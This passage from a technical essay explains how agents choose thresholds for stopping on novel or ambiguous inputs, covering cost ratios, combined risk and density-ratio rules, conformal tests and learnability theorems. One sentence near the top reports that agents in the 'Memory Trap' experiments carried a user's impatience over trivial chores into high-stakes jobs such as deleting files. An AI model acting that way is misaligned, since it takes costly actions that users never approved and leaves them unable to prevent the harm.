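The figures are again illustrative, and reading would need a lower threshold if the folder might hold medical records. But the agent's doubt about the folder is the same in all three rows, and only the harm differs. A single alarm set at the threshold for deletion would interrupt the user over nearly every file the agent wanted to read, while one set at the threshold for reading would let many bad deletions through. A detector is more useful if it outputs a probability, which the agent can compare with the threshold for each action.

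The agents in the Memory Trap experiments arguably failed to do this. A user's impatience over a trivial chore shows only that $F$ is high relative to $M$ for that chore, but the agents applied what they learned from it to jobs where $M$ was far larger.

### When a detector is worse than none

Suppose an agent handles 100,000 inputs, of which 100 are novel, and its detector has two settings. Setting A wrongly flags 5% of the 99,900 known inputs, which makes 4,995 false novelties, and it catches 80 of the novel inputs. Setting B wrongly flags 1%, or 999, and catches 60. With no detector, the agent misses all 100 novelties but never stops needlessly. With $F = 1$, the total cost is the number of false novelties plus $M$ times the number of missed ones:

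| Cost of a missed novelty | Setting A | Setting B | No detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| $M = 500$ | **14,995** | 20,999 | 50,000 |
| $M = 50$ | 5,995 | **2,999** | 5,000 |
| $M = 10$ | 5,195 | 1,399 | **1,000** |

When $M$ is 50, setting A is worse than having no detector, even though it catches four out of five novelties. When $M$ is 10, both settings are worse than having no detector.

Let $M$ be the cost of a missed novelty, measured in needless stops. B is worth using once $M$ exceeds about 17. Moving from B to A catches 20 more novelties but causes 3,996 more needless stops, so A is better than B only if $M$ exceeds about 200. If $M$ is above roughly 4,750, even A misses too many novelties, and the agent would do better to be cautious about every input, at a fixed cost of 99,900.

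The two-action threshold gives a quick check on whether a detector's alarms are worth acting on. With $M = 50$, the threshold is 2.0%. At setting A, 80 of the 5,075 alarms are genuine (1.6%), so the agent loses by acting on them. At setting B, 60 of the 1,059 alarms are genuine (5.7%), so the agent gains by acting on them.

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) builds this comparison into its tests of systems that recognise a speaker's voice. NIST (2024) divides a system's cost by the cost of always accepting or always rejecting the speaker without listening to the recording, whichever is lower. A score above 1 means that the system is worse than having no system. On this scale, setting A scores 0.30 when $M$ is 500, 1.20 when $M$ is 50 and 5.2 when $M$ is 10. Knowing only that the detector catches 80% of novelties is therefore not enough to decide whether to use it.

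### What the rule assumes

The rule requires a value for the cost ratio, which is hard to supply when a needless stop wastes minutes and a missed novelty may result in someone losing a leg. Franc and colleagues note that the costs are often measured in different physical units, and they also study rules that limit error rates instead of using a cost ratio.

Adding up costs across inputs assumes that the 5,000th needless stop costs the same as the first. In the San Francisco power cut, later stops evidently cost more, because each request to Waymo's remote staff lengthened the wait for the next car. Alarm fatigue also changes the totals. If an operator at setting A ignored a random half of the 5,075 alarms because there were so many, the agent would drive on past about 60 novelties. With $M = 500$, the total cost would then be about 32,500, well above the 20,999 for setting B, assuming that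 B's shorter list kept the operator's attention.

The rule also assumes calibrated probabilities. If a detector is calibrated, 1% of the inputs to which it assigns a 1% chance of novelty are novel. Poor calibration does more damage when $M$ is large. If the true probability is $q$ and the threshold is $t$, an agent that picks the wrong option loses $(F+M)\,|q-t|$ on average. When $q$ is one percentage point from the threshold and $M = F = 1$, this loss is 0.02. Raising $M$ to 500 increases it to about 5.

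It also matters whether the detector overestimates or underestimates the chance of novelty. Suppose the robot, with its threshold of 0.2%, meets a surface that has a 1% chance of being novel, but its detector estimates 0.1%. The robot drives on and loses 4 minutes more, on average, than if it had stopped. If the true chance is 0.1% and the detector estimates 1%, the robot stops and loses half a minute more, on average, than if it had driven on. Overestimating the chance of novelty loses at most $F$ on a single input, whereas underestimating it can lose up to $M$. Such small probabilities are also hard to check. A thousand inputs with a true probability of 0.1% contain one novelty on average, so a developer needs many thousands of labelled examples to tell 0.1% from 0.2%.

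*Multiple Reject Thresholds* shows that Chow's rule does not give the best trade-off between errors and rejections when the estimated probabilities contain errors, and proposes separate thresholds for different classes. Rothblum and Yona keep a single threshold but move it to minimize the worst-case loss when every estimate may be off by up to some margin. In their medical example, treating a sick patient does 19 times as much good as treating a healthy one does harm, so the usual threshold for treatment is a 5% chance of illness. By their formula, a margin of 6 percentage points lowers the threshold to 4%, and a margin of 10 lowers it to zero, which means treating everybody.

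Guarding against the worst case can add a lot to the total cost. For the robot with $M = 500$, a margin of 0.4 points would make it stop at everything. In the 100,000-input example, stopping at everything would cost nearly seven times as much as setting A.

Rothblum and Yona also tested a milder version, based on average rather than maximum error, on data from 2,159 patients with brain injuries. Their model predicted death within six months and was well calibrated overall, but much less so for patients who had been short of oxygen. For that group, using the model was worse at some cost ratios than ignoring it and treating everyone or no one. Moving the threshold effectively removed this harm. When the model had plenty of training data, however, allowing for too large an error made decisions worse, so the adjustment helps only if someone knows roughly how wrong the probabilities are.

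A developer with enough labelled examples can try many thresholds and add up the costs of each, much as in the table for settings A and B, instead of relying on the probabilities. Elkan recommends choosing the threshold by experiment for classifiers that rank inputs correctly but give probabilities too close to 0 or 1, and the widely used library scikit-learn now includes a tool for tuning thresholds to costs. The result still depends on which novel inputs the developer collected, so a threshold that works well for wet concrete and fallen branches may be far too high for kinds of input missing from the examples.

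## What if a familiar input is also hard?

The two-action rule assumes an agent does well whenever it acts on a known input. But some known inputs are hard, like the smudged house number that could be a 1 or a 7. The delivery robot may do better to call its operator than to risk leaving the groceries at the wrong door.

### Why two fields grew up around one decision

*Classification with Reject Option* (2025) calls abstaining "ambiguity rejection" when the right label is unclear and "novelty rejection" when little or no training data resembled the input. *Interpretable and Fair Mechanisms for Abstaining Classifiers* (2025) treats the two as separate frameworks and places selective prediction under ambiguity rejection. Out-of-distribution (OOD) detection belongs under novelty rejection.

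One likely reason for the split is that the two problems have different ideal scores. For hard known inputs, the best score is the chance that the classifier's answer is wrong. Developers can estimate this from labelled examples of known inputs, without guessing what novel inputs will look like. *Evaluating Epistemic Uncertainty* (2026) uses the Neyman–Pearson lemma to show that the best score for separating novel inputs from known ones is the density ratio. But even a perfect density ratio wouldn't help the robot decide between a 1 and a 7.

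In *From Misclassifications to Outliers*, Li, Sha and colleagues (2026) describe two research communities with separate benchmarks and algorithms. A typical OOD test measures only how well a detector tells two collections of images apart. According to Narasimhan and colleagues, OOD detectors tend to flag known images that the classifier would get wrong. The test counts those flags as mistakes, although an agent that acted on them would avoid some wrong answers.

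*Filtering instances and rejecting predictions to obtain reliable models in healthcare* (2025) proposes a method that abstains mainly on ambiguous cases. The paper leaves a strategy for both ambiguous and novel cases to future work.

### Three errors and one rule

*Selective classification with OOD detection* (SCOD) combines the two problems. The agent can now make three errors: it can answer wrongly on a known input, abstain on a known input, or answer on a novel one. In their 2023 paper, Franc and colleagues give each error a cost. If a wrong answer on a known input costs 1, the costs are:

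| | Known input | Novel input |
|---|---|---|
| **The agent answers** | 0 if right, 1 if wrong | $e_2$ |
| **The agent abstains** | $e_1$ | $e_3$ |

Answering on a novel input must cost more than abstaining on it, so $e_2 > e_3$.

Let $r(x)$ be the *conditional risk*, the average cost of the classifier's best answer if the input $x$ is known. With these costs, it is the chance that the answer is wrong, so a classifier that is 99% sure has $r = 0.01$. As before, $g(x)$ is the density ratio, $\pi$ is the base rate of novelty, and $q$ is the probability that this input is novel.

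Answering costs $(1-q)\,r + q\,e_2$ on average, and abstaining costs $(1-q)\,e_1 + q\,e_3$. The agent should abstain when answering costs more. Dividing both sides by $1-q$ and collecting the terms for novel inputs gives

$$r(x) + (e_2 - e_3)\,\frac{q}{1-q} > e_1.$$

By Bayes' rule, $q/(1-q)$ equals $g(x)\,\pi/(1-\pi)$. The agent should therefore abstain when

$$r(x) + (e_2 - e_3)\,\frac{\pi}{1-\pi}\,g(x) > e_1.$$

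This is the two-action rule with $M = e_2 - e_3$ and $F = e_1 - r(x)$. A needless stop does less harm when the agent might have answered wrongly anyway, so a lower probability of novelty justifies stopping at a hard input.

Franc and colleagues also prove that when the agent answers, it should give the same answer it would give if there were no novel inputs. A developer can therefore train the classifier first and add the abstention rule afterwards.

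Suppose the delivery robot sorts surfaces into pavement, gravel and grass to choose its speed. A wrong label costs five minutes, a call to the operator costs one minute, and driving onto a novel surface costs 250 minutes more than stopping at it. In units of five minutes, $e_1 = 0.2$ and $e_2 - e_3 = 50$. The columns headed "score" give the left side of the rule, which the robot compares with 0.2:

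| Surface | $r$ | $g$ | Score at $\pi = 0.001$ | Decision | Score at $\pi = 0.0001$ | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smooth grey slab | 0.01 | 10 | 0.51 | Abstain | 0.06 | Answer |
| Worn pavement | 0.05 | 1 | 0.10 | Answer | 0.06 | Answer |
| Muddy gravel | 0.30 | 0.1 | 0.31 | Abstain | 0.30 | Abstain |

The classifier gives the slab a 99% probability of being pavement rather than gravel or grass, but the slab might be none of the three. At the higher base rate, its chance of being novel is about 1%. With 50 units at stake, the expected loss from driving on is about half a unit, which is more than the loss from making a call, so the robot should stop. If novel surfaces were ten times rarer, it should drive on. It should stop at the muddy gravel at either base rate because the label is uncertain, even though the surface looks thoroughly familiar.

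Chow's rule alone would send the robot onto the slab. A rule based on the density ratio alone would stop it only when $g$ exceeded about 4, so it would accept the muddy gravel and get the label wrong 30% of the time. The combined rule also stops the robot when $r$ and $g$ are both moderately high. With $r = 0.15$ and $g = 1.5$, the combined score is about 0.23, which is enough to stop the robot, although neither rule alone would.

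Narasimhan and colleagues reached a rule of the same form by a slightly different route. They give weight $c_{\text{in}}$ to abstaining on a known input, $c_{\text{out}}$ to answering on a novel one, and the remaining $1 - c_{\text{in}} - c_{\text{out}}$ to a wrong answer on a known input. The agent should abstain when

$$(1 - c_{\text{in}} - c_{\text{out}})\,r(x) + c_{\text{out}}\,g(x) > c_{\text{in}}.$$

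Dividing by the first weight gives Franc and colleagues' rule, with the base rate absorbed into the weights. The robot's penalties at $\pi = 0.001$ correspond to $c_{\text{in}} = 0.16$ and $c_{\text{out}} = 0.04$, which leaves 0.80 for wrong answers.

The rule has two special cases. If $c_{\text{out}} = 0$, accepting a novel input carries no penalty, and the agent follows Chow's rule, abstaining when $r$ exceeds $c_{\text{in}}/(1-c_{\text{in}})$. If $c_{\text{in}} + c_{\text{out}} = 1$, wrong answers on known inputs carry no penalty, and the agent does pure OOD detection, abstaining when $g$ exceeds $c_{\text{in}}/(1-c_{\text{in}})$.

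### Why softmax confidence can fail

Most neural classifiers end with a *softmax*, which turns the network's raw scores into probabilities that add up to 1 across the known classes. The largest probability is called the softmax confidence. The simplest way to apply Chow's rule is to abstain when this confidence is low, and many researchers also use low confidence to detect novel inputs. But the probabilities add up to 1 even when the input belongs to none of the known classes.

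An example from Narasimhan and colleagues can be applied to ten classes, one of which is missing from the training data. Suppose an input is equally likely to belong to each of the nine known classes. Its softmax confidence is then 1/9, or about 11%, whether the chance that it belongs to the tenth class is 1% or 99%. Any confidence threshold therefore makes the agent either abstain in both cases or answer in both, though the best rule would usually treat them differently.

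Softmax confidence can be higher for a new input than for a familiar one. It is the probability of the leading class divided by the total probability of the known classes, so it can rise as that total shrinks. Suppose one surface is 60% likely to be pavement and 40% likely to be gravel, while another has a 9% chance of being pavement, a 1% chance of being gravel and a 90% chance of being something new. The softmax confidence is 60% for the first surface and 90% for the second. A robot that calls its operator when confidence is below 80% would stop at the familiar surface and drive onto the new one.

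Using the largest raw score instead of the softmax probability doesn't reliably solve this, because that score also contains no information about the novel distribution. But these are worst cases, and Narasimhan and colleagues call softmax confidence a remarkably effective baseline for OOD detection, so experiments are needed to measure how much a second score adds.

### Experiments with estimated scores

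A *plug-in* method puts estimates of $r$ and $g$ into the rule. One minus the softmax confidence is a natural estimate of $r$. The density ratio is harder to estimate because it depends on what the novel inputs will be. Narasimhan and colleagues tried replacing it with existing OOD scores, which need no novel examples. One was the L1 norm of the network's internal features, which measures their size. Another was the residual, which measures how far those features lie from the directions in which the training examples vary most.

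They trained a network on CIFAR-100, a collection of small photographs in 100 classes, and tested it on equal numbers of known and novel images. Any answer on a novel image had a penalty of 0.75, and a wrong answer on a known image had a penalty of 0.25. The table below shows the average penalty per answered image across all rates of abstention, so lower is better. SIRC is an earlier method that multiplies its two scores instead of adding them, and the table includes the better of its two versions.

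| Novel images | Softmax confidence | SIRC | Plug-in, L1 norm | Plug-in, residual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| House numbers | 0.318 | 0.270 | 0.223 | **0.204** |
| Places | 0.337 | 0.330 | **0.286** | 0.308 |
| Textures | 0.350 | 0.325 | **0.241** | 0.461 |

The plug-in rule reduced the cost substantially when its OOD score was good. But on textures, the version that used the residual score did much worse than softmax confidence alone. The residual score ranked a random texture as more novel than a random known image only 43% of the time, which is worse than chance.

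The second score helped more when missed novelty was weighted more heavily. On house numbers, the residual version's advantage over softmax confidence was 0.033 when the two errors had equal weight and 0.165 when answering on a novel image had a weight of 0.9.

The choice of score mattered just as much on ImageNet, a larger collection with 1,000 classes. The residual version beat softmax confidence on five of eight collections of novel images, while the L1 version did worse than softmax confidence on all eight. Both used the same formula, so the difference came from the estimates. Narasimhan and colleagues acknowledge that their method works only as well as it estimates the density ratio.

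Franc and colleagues found smaller gains in their 2023 experiments. Their "double-score" method combined softmax confidence with a nearest-neighbour score, which measures an image's distance from the training examples in the network's feature space. The known images came from CIFAR-10, which has ten classes, and the novel ones from CIFAR-100. Every method answered on 80% of the known images and at most 21% of the novel ones. The error rate on answered known images was 0.676% for softmax confidence, 0.665% for the nearest-neighbour score and 0.652% for the combination. The combination therefore made about one fewer mistake per 4,000 answers than softmax confidence. Franc and colleagues write that their combinations consistently did better on all measures, but their results contain exceptions. When the known images were handwritten digits and the novel ones were clothes, an existing detector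 called REACT separated known from novel images better than either combination.

### Learning what novelty looks like

The gains were much larger when Franc and colleagues learned the density ratio from data in their later work on SCOD. Their method, POSCOD, needs a labelled set of known images and an unlabelled mixture of known and novel ones, such as a deployed system might record. It trains a second classifier to tell the two sets apart. If a share $\pi'$ of the mixture is novel, an image is

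$$(1-\pi') + \pi' g(x)$$

times as common in the mixture as among known images. The method estimates this ratio and $\pi'$, then solves for $g$.

They tested it on a mixture of images, half known (from ImageNet) and half novel. The figures are percentages that give equal weight to the error rate on answered known images and the share of novel images accepted. They are averaged over all rates of answering known images, and lower is again better.

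| Novel images | Softmax confidence | Learned density ratio | Both, combined by SIRC | Both, added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SSB-hard | 17.5 | 14.3 | 14.3 | **6.4** |
| NINCO | 13.6 | 16.7 | 12.7 | **7.4** |
| iNaturalist | 9.4 | 12.7 | 8.0 | **4.2** |
| Textures | 12.2 | 13.2 | 10.5 | **4.4** |
| OpenImage-O | 11.1 | 15.7 | 9.8 | **6.5** |

The learned density ratio alone was worse than softmax confidence on four of the five collections, but their sum beat both on all five. This is good evidence for the rule but weaker evidence that it will work in deployment, because the novel images in the mixture came from the same collections as those in the test. When Franc and colleagues used off-the-shelf OOD scores instead, the best sum scored 17.4 on SSB-hard, barely better than softmax confidence, and the best SIRC combination scored 17.0.

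Narasimhan and colleagues also trained a method on mixtures, and it did worse when the novelties changed between training and testing. After training on a mixture that contained textures, it did well on textures, with a cost of 0.218 against 0.402 for softmax confidence. When it was trained on assorted other images and tested on house numbers, its cost was 0.289, well above the 0.204 of the residual version, which was trained on no novel images.

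The ratio is also harder to learn when novel images are rare. If half the images in the mixture are novel, an image with $g = 10$ is 5.5 times as common in the mixture as among known images. If only one in 1,000 is novel, the same image is 1.009 times as common, and the second classifier has to detect a difference of less than 1%. Franc and colleagues report that their results hold for a wide range of mixtures, but a delivery robot would probably need a very large number of recordings to learn the ratio this way.

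Franc and colleagues prove that, without assumptions about the distributions, no algorithm is guaranteed to get close to the best rule from known examples alone, however many it has. For example, the same pictures of dry pavement could come from a town where the novel surfaces are wet concrete or from one where they are sheets of ice, and the best rule differs between the two.

### Two thresholds or one?

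*CORE* (2026), a later paper, combines the scores differently. It puts a confidence score and a "membership" score on a common scale and adds them, because the two fail on different novel inputs. It uses the sum only for OOD detection and weights both scores equally, regardless of how harmful each type of error is.

Li and colleagues instead use two thresholds, and their system answers only if an OOD score and a confidence score both pass. With exact values of $r$ and $g$ and fixed costs, this cannot do better than the sum, and it would miss the surface that was moderately suspicious on both counts. But real scores are rough and on unrelated scales, and separate thresholds avoid converting one into the other.

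Li and colleagues also retested the plug-in method and found little benefit. Compared with softmax confidence, the L1 version performed almost identically on CIFAR-100, and both versions were slightly worse on ImageNet. This may be partly because they counted an accepted novel image as one error, the same as a wrong answer. Narasimhan and colleagues had also found the smallest gains when the two errors had equal weight. The methods may rank differently for a robot that loses 50 times as much by failing to recognize wet concrete as novel as it does by giving a wrong label.

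Using two thresholds helped more when the novel images looked clearly different from the known ones. For clearly different images, such as digits and textures, the best second score reduced the average error rate on answered CIFAR-100 tests from 0.368 to 0.313. For novel images that resembled the known ones, the rate fell only from 0.202 to 0.196. Wet concrete that looks like pavement is closer to the second case. With a newer network, DINOv3, on ImageNet, the error rate for similar-looking images fell more, from 0.168 to 0.146.

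These comparisons favour two thresholds by construction, because they use the best pair for the test data, and the second threshold can be set to have no effect if its score is useless. Li and colleagues therefore also chose thresholds using CIFAR-10 as the novel data, then tested them on handwritten digits. They measured F1, which rewards accepting correct answers and penalises accepting anything else. The two thresholds scored 26.0, against 24.9 for the better single one. Thresholds tuned to the digits would have scored 31.9, so knowing the type of novelty in advance would have raised the score several times as much as adding the second threshold did.

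Improving the classifier also helped. Li and colleagues' training recipe, SURE+, which includes training on blended and distorted images, raised accuracy on CIFAR-100 from 77.3% to 81.7%. With softmax confidence alone, the improved classifier had an error rate of 0.314 on clearly different novel images, about as good as the best result from using a second score with the ordinary classifier. On similar-looking novel images, the rate was 0.173, better than the ordinary classifier's result with any second score. Adding a nearest-neighbour score to the improved classifier lowered the rate for clearly different images to 0.253 but left the rate for similar-looking ones at 0.173.

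## What if the costs or the odds of novelty are unknown?

The delivery robot's decisions have so far depended on two invented numbers: a missed novelty counted as 500 times as bad as a needless call, and one input in 1,000 was novel. Real developers often know neither number. Setting the cost ratio requires weighing minutes of delay against injuries, which have no common unit. The base rate is also hard to estimate, because nobody has a sample of the inputs the robot has yet to meet. As Fang, Li and colleagues point out in *Is Out-of-Distribution Detection Learnable?* (2022), known examples contain no information about how often novel inputs will appear.

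Some decision rules work without the costs, the odds of novelty, or both. Each requires some other choice instead, usually one that amounts to a judgement about harm.

### Limits instead of prices

A developer who can't quantify how bad an error is may still be able to say how often it is tolerable. The Neyman-Pearson approach limits one error rate and makes the other as low as possible. Suppose the robot may stop at no more than 5% of known inputs. The best rule ranks inputs by density ratio, from least to most novel-looking, and stops the robot at those above a threshold that 5% of known inputs exceed.

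Like any threshold, the 5% limit implies a cost ratio that depends on the base rate, the share of inputs that are novel. In the earlier comparison, where one input in 1,000 was novel, detector setting A (which flags 5% of known inputs) was better than B (which flags 1%) only if a missed novelty cost at least 200 times as much as a needless stop. That ratio falls to about 20 if one input in 100 is novel, and to about 2 if one in ten is. A developer who prefers A because 5% is a customary limit is therefore making an unstated assumption about the combination of costs and base rate.

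Franc and colleagues extend this approach to agents that can also answer wrongly on known inputs. In their *bounded TPR-FPR model*, the developer sets a minimum share of known inputs that the system must accept and a maximum share of novel inputs that it may accept. Within those limits, the system minimises its error rate on the known inputs it accepts. The best rule is to abstain when

$$r(x) + \mu\,g(x) > \lambda,$$

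where $r$ is again the conditional risk and $g$ the density ratio. This has the same form as the cost-based rule, but the limits determine $\mu$ and $\lambda$, so nobody has to supply costs or a base rate.

Unlike costs, limits can be impossible to meet. In a test on synthetic data, Franc and colleagues required each method to accept at least 70% of known inputs and at most 20% of novel ones. Their combined score had an error rate of 13.3% on accepted known inputs. Two single-score methods had rates of 14.3% and 15.7%, and a third couldn't satisfy both limits.

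Their *bounded precision-recall model* limits precision instead of the share of novel inputs accepted. Precision is the share of accepted inputs that really are known. If the agent wrongly rejects a share $f$ of known inputs and wrongly accepts a share $m$ of novel ones, its precision is

$$\frac{(1-\pi)(1-f)}{(1-\pi)(1-f) + \pi m},$$

which depends on the base rate $\pi$. A detector with $f = 5\%$ and $m = 20\%$ has a precision of 99.98% if one input in 1,000 is novel, but 97.7% if one in ten is. Precision is also a lenient standard when novelty is rare. At a base rate of one in 1,000, an agent that accepted every novel input would still have a precision of 99.9%. A limit of 99% sounds strict, but it would allow this agent to drive into every wet slab it met.

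Both models describe the best rule for someone who knows the distribution of novel inputs. Without that knowledge, a developer can check the limit on known inputs but not the one on novel inputs.

### Conformal novelty tests

Bates, Candès and colleagues (2021), in *Testing for Outliers with Conformal p-values*, show how to limit false novelty using known examples alone. The basic test has five steps:

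1. Split the recordings of known inputs into two sets.
2. Use one set to train a score $s$ that is low for unusual inputs.
3. Compute the score for each of the $n$ inputs in the other set, called the calibration set.
4. For a new input $x$, count the calibration inputs that score as low or lower, and compute

$$p(x) = \frac{1 + \#\{i : s(x_i) \le s(x)\}}{n+1}.$$

5. Flag $x$ as novel if $p(x)$ is at most $\alpha$, the chosen limit on false novelty.

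Suppose the robot has 999 calibration inputs, and 12 of them score no higher than a new surface. Then $p = 13/1{,}000$, or 1.3%. The robot flags the surface if $\alpha$ is 5% but not if $\alpha$ is 1%.

The test works because a known input's score is equally likely to take any of the 1,000 possible ranks, provided the input comes independently from the same distribution as the calibration inputs. It therefore has a 5% chance of being among the lowest 50. This holds for any score, however poor. A random score would also flag 5% of known inputs, but it would miss 95% of novel ones. The guarantee therefore covers false novelty but does not, by itself, show how often the test misses novel inputs.

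A small calibration set makes this worse. With $n$ calibration inputs, $p$ can't be lower than $1/(n+1)$, which is 1% when $n$ is 99. If the developer then sets $\alpha$ at 0.5%, the robot never flags anything, so it stays within the limit but misses every novelty.

The guarantee is also an average over calibration sets, whereas a developer normally has only one. With 99 calibration inputs and a limit of 5%, about one developer in ten would get a detector that flags more than 8% of known inputs. With 999 inputs, hardly any would. Bates and colleagues provide an adjusted test that stays within the limit for a chosen share of developers, such as 95%, but the adjustment can make the test miss more novel inputs.

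Sharing one calibration set also makes the p-values for different inputs dependent. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) illustrates how a chance shift in the calibration scores moves all the p-values in the same direction. This can invalidate methods that pool p-values to check whether a whole batch is free of novelty. Bates and colleagues calculate that when a large batch has three times as many inputs as the calibration set, one standard method's false-alarm rate is 20.5% instead of the nominal 5%.

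An operator may care more about the share of alarms that are false than about the share of known inputs that trigger an alarm. Bates and colleagues prove that the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, a common method for limiting the expected share of false alarms, still works with these p-values. Because the actual share can exceed the expected one, *Everywhere Valid Bounds on False Discovery Proportions in Conformal Inference* (2026) derives upper bounds on the actual share.

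All of this depends on what the calibration set contains. *Robust Conformal Outlier Detection under Contaminated Reference Data* (2025) examines sets that contain unnoticed outliers. Suppose 50 of the robot's 999 calibration images show wet concrete, and wet concrete always gets the lowest scores. A new image of wet concrete is then equally likely to have any rank from lowest to 51st lowest, so at a limit of 1% the robot flags it only about 20% of the time, whereas with a clean set it would flag every such image. The false novelty rate also falls below the limit, so a developer who monitored only false alarms would think the detector was doing well.

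### Open space risk

Another approach is to distrust any input that lies far from the training data. Bendale and Boult (2014), in *Towards Open World Recognition*, define *open space* as everything more than a distance $r$ from every known training example, within some large ball $S_o$ that contains all the examples. If $f$ is 1 where the robot would label a surface "pavement" and 0 elsewhere, the *open space risk* is

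$$R_O(f) = \frac{\int_O f(x)\,dx}{\int_{S_o} f(x)\,dx},$$

where $O$ is the open space. It is the share of the "pavement" region that lies far from any training example. If the region has an area of 10 and an area of 4 is open space, the risk is 0.4. The system should minimise $R_O + \lambda R_E$, where $R_E$ measures errors on the training data and $\lambda$ sets how much those errors count.

This penalises a weakness of many classifiers. A linear classifier separates pavement from gravel with a flat boundary and gives its highest confidence scores to inputs far from that boundary, including ones that resemble nothing in its training data, so rejecting inputs near the boundary doesn't catch them. Bendale and Boult prove that a threshold on a classifier's score can reduce open space risk to any level, even zero, if the score falls with distance from the training examples. They warn that at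 zero risk the system may generalise little or not at all. The robot might then stop at almost every paving stone it hadn't already photographed.

The formula contains no base rate and no cost of a missed novelty. It counts every unit of open space equally, whether it corresponds to wet concrete, harmless confetti or nothing that exists. The developer also has to choose $r$ and $\lambda$. If a larger $r$ reduced the open part of the "pavement" region from 4 to 1, the risk would fall from 0.4 to 0.1, although the robot would behave the same way.

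### When can an agent learn to detect novelty?

In later work on SCOD, Franc and colleagues proved that known examples alone can't guarantee a nearly optimal rule. This suggests that even better algorithms will need some assumption like the choice of a distance. Fang and colleagues had reached a similar result earlier. They also studied when detection is *learnable*, meaning that some algorithm approaches the best rule available to it as known examples accumulate.

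One obstacle is that known and novel inputs can overlap. If dry pavement and wet concrete produce a certain grey image equally often, the robot should usually accept that image when wet concrete is rare and reject it when wet concrete is common. Its recordings of known surfaces are the same in both cases, so an algorithm that learns only from them must choose the same rule for both, and that rule will be wrong in one of them. To learn from known examples alone, the algorithm needs a single rule that is close to the best possible on both known and novel inputs.

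Even without overlap, detection may not be learnable. Fang and colleagues proved that standard fully connected neural networks can learn it across all non-overlapping cases only if the number of possible inputs is finite. Digital images meet this condition, but even a 100-by-100-pixel greyscale camera with 256 brightness levels can produce more than $10^{24{,}000}$ different pictures. The result doesn't guarantee that a realistic number of examples will be enough.

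In a longer paper, *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection* (2024), Fang and colleagues found similar limits for detectors that only have to rank inputs from familiar to novel. The quality of a ranking doesn't depend on the base rate, so the difficulty would remain even if a developer knew how common novelty was.

Garov and Chaudhuri (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, proved that a lack of overlap isn't enough to make detection learnable, even when an algorithm may use any rule. This disproved a conjecture by Fang and colleagues. They also worked out which further assumptions do make detection learnable. In the middle column below, the number of examples needed can depend on the known distribution, while in the right-hand column one number must work for all known distributions.

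| Assumption about known and novel inputs | Learnable? | With one fixed number of examples? |
|---|---|---|
| They never overlap | No | No |
| They are more than a distance $\tau$ apart | Yes | Yes, if known inputs fill a region of limited size |
| They never overlap, and one of the two has a smooth density | Yes | Yes, if known inputs fill a region of limited size |
| They never overlap, and the known region is convex (has no dents or holes) | Not with two or more features | No |
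| As above, and known inputs have a probability density | Yes | No |

Garov and Chaudhuri's basic method accepts an input only if no novel distribution compatible with the assumptions and the training data could have produced it. When known and novel inputs are more than $\tau$ apart, the method accepts every input within $\tau$ of a training example. The agent never misses a novelty, and it makes fewer false novelty errors as training examples cover more of the known region.

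Here $\tau$ plays the same role as Bendale and Boult's $r$, and the developer can't learn its true value from known examples. If $\tau$ is set too high, the robot drives onto wet concrete that looks much like pavement, and if it is too low, the robot needs an enormous number of examples. For instance, if known surfaces can take any value from 0 to 1 on each feature and $\tau$ is 0.1, covering them all takes at least 32 examples with two features but nearly four billion with ten.

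These theorems concern the worst case, and detectors often work reasonably well in tests. Garov and Chaudhuri suggest that real data and benchmarks may have properties that help detection, such as a gap between known and novel inputs. Fang and colleagues conclude that detection is learnable when novel images differ clearly from known ones in subject and style, but may not be when they resemble them. A good score on a benchmark of clearly different images is therefore little evidence that a robot will recognise wet concrete.

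### Preparing for the worst

A developer who can't estimate the base rate may still be willing to give a range for it. One rule, *minimax*, is to choose the option with the lowest worst-case cost in that range. Another, *minimax regret*, is to compare each option with the one that would have been best in hindsight, and choose the option whose largest shortfall is smallest.

The two can disagree. Suppose a missed novelty costs 50 times as much as a needless stop, and between 0 and 500 of the robot's next 100,000 inputs will be novel. The costs, in needless stops, are:

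| | No novel inputs | 500 novel inputs | Worst cost | Worst regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Setting A** | 5,000 | 9,975 | **9,975** | 5,000 |
| **Setting B** | 1,000 | 10,995 | 10,995 | **1,020** |
| **No detector** | 0 | 25,000 | 25,000 | 15,025 |

Minimax selects A because A has the lowest cost when novelty is common. Minimax regret selects B because B's cost is never far from that of the best option. But if the range extended to 1,000 novel inputs, B's worst regret would rise to 6,040, and both rules would select A. The choice therefore depends heavily on the upper end of the range, which is a guess because the developer doesn't know how common novelty will be.

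Jeffrey (1956), in *Valuation and Acceptance of Scientific Hypotheses*, called minimax the counsel of extreme pessimism. It often amounts to calculating expected costs using the least favourable odds, as though nature were a malevolent opponent who knew what the decision-maker valued. Jeffrey accepted that such caution is sometimes wise, but noted that there was no account of when it is.

A less extreme way to be cautious is to minimize *conditional value at risk* (CVaR), the average loss over a chosen share of the worst outcomes, such as the worst 1%. CVaR requires probabilities, so it helps most when the odds are roughly known but someone is reluctant to let many small gains offset a rare disaster.

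Suppose the robot meets a surface that has a 0.1% chance of being wet concrete. As before, driving on takes 520 minutes of staff time if the surface is wet concrete and none if it isn't, while calling takes 20 minutes if it is and 1 minute if it isn't.

| | Average cost | Average over the worst 1% |
|---|---|---|
| **Drive on** | **0.52** | 52 |
| **Call the operator** | 1.02 | **2.9** |

The robot drives on if it minimises expected cost but calls if it minimises CVaR. Considering only the worst 1% of outcomes lowers its threshold for calling from 0.2% to 0.002%. An expected-cost agent would use that lower threshold if a missed novelty cost about 50,000 minutes instead of 500, so choosing the size of the tail is another way of choosing a cost ratio.

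The answer also depends on what counts as one outcome. Over 100,000 independent crossings like this one, driving on would lose about 66,000 minutes on average in the worst 1% of cases, while calling every time would lose about 102,000. An agent that applied CVaR to the total would drive on. That may be reasonable if the loss is staff time at a single company. It is harder to defend if the loss is an injury to a pedestrian, who doesn't benefit from the time saved on the other 99,999 crossings.

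### Can evidence be enough without a judgement of harm?

Philosophers of science have long debated whether anyone can decide how much evidence is enough without considering the harm of being wrong. They call the chance of wrongly accepting or rejecting a hypothesis *inductive risk*. Rudner (1953), in *The Scientist Qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments*, argued that evidence never fully verifies a hypothesis, so a scientist who accepts one must judge that the evidence is strong enough. How strong it needs to be depends on how serious a mistake would be. Accepting that a drug contains no lethal amount of poison takes more evidence than accepting that a batch of belt buckles is sound.

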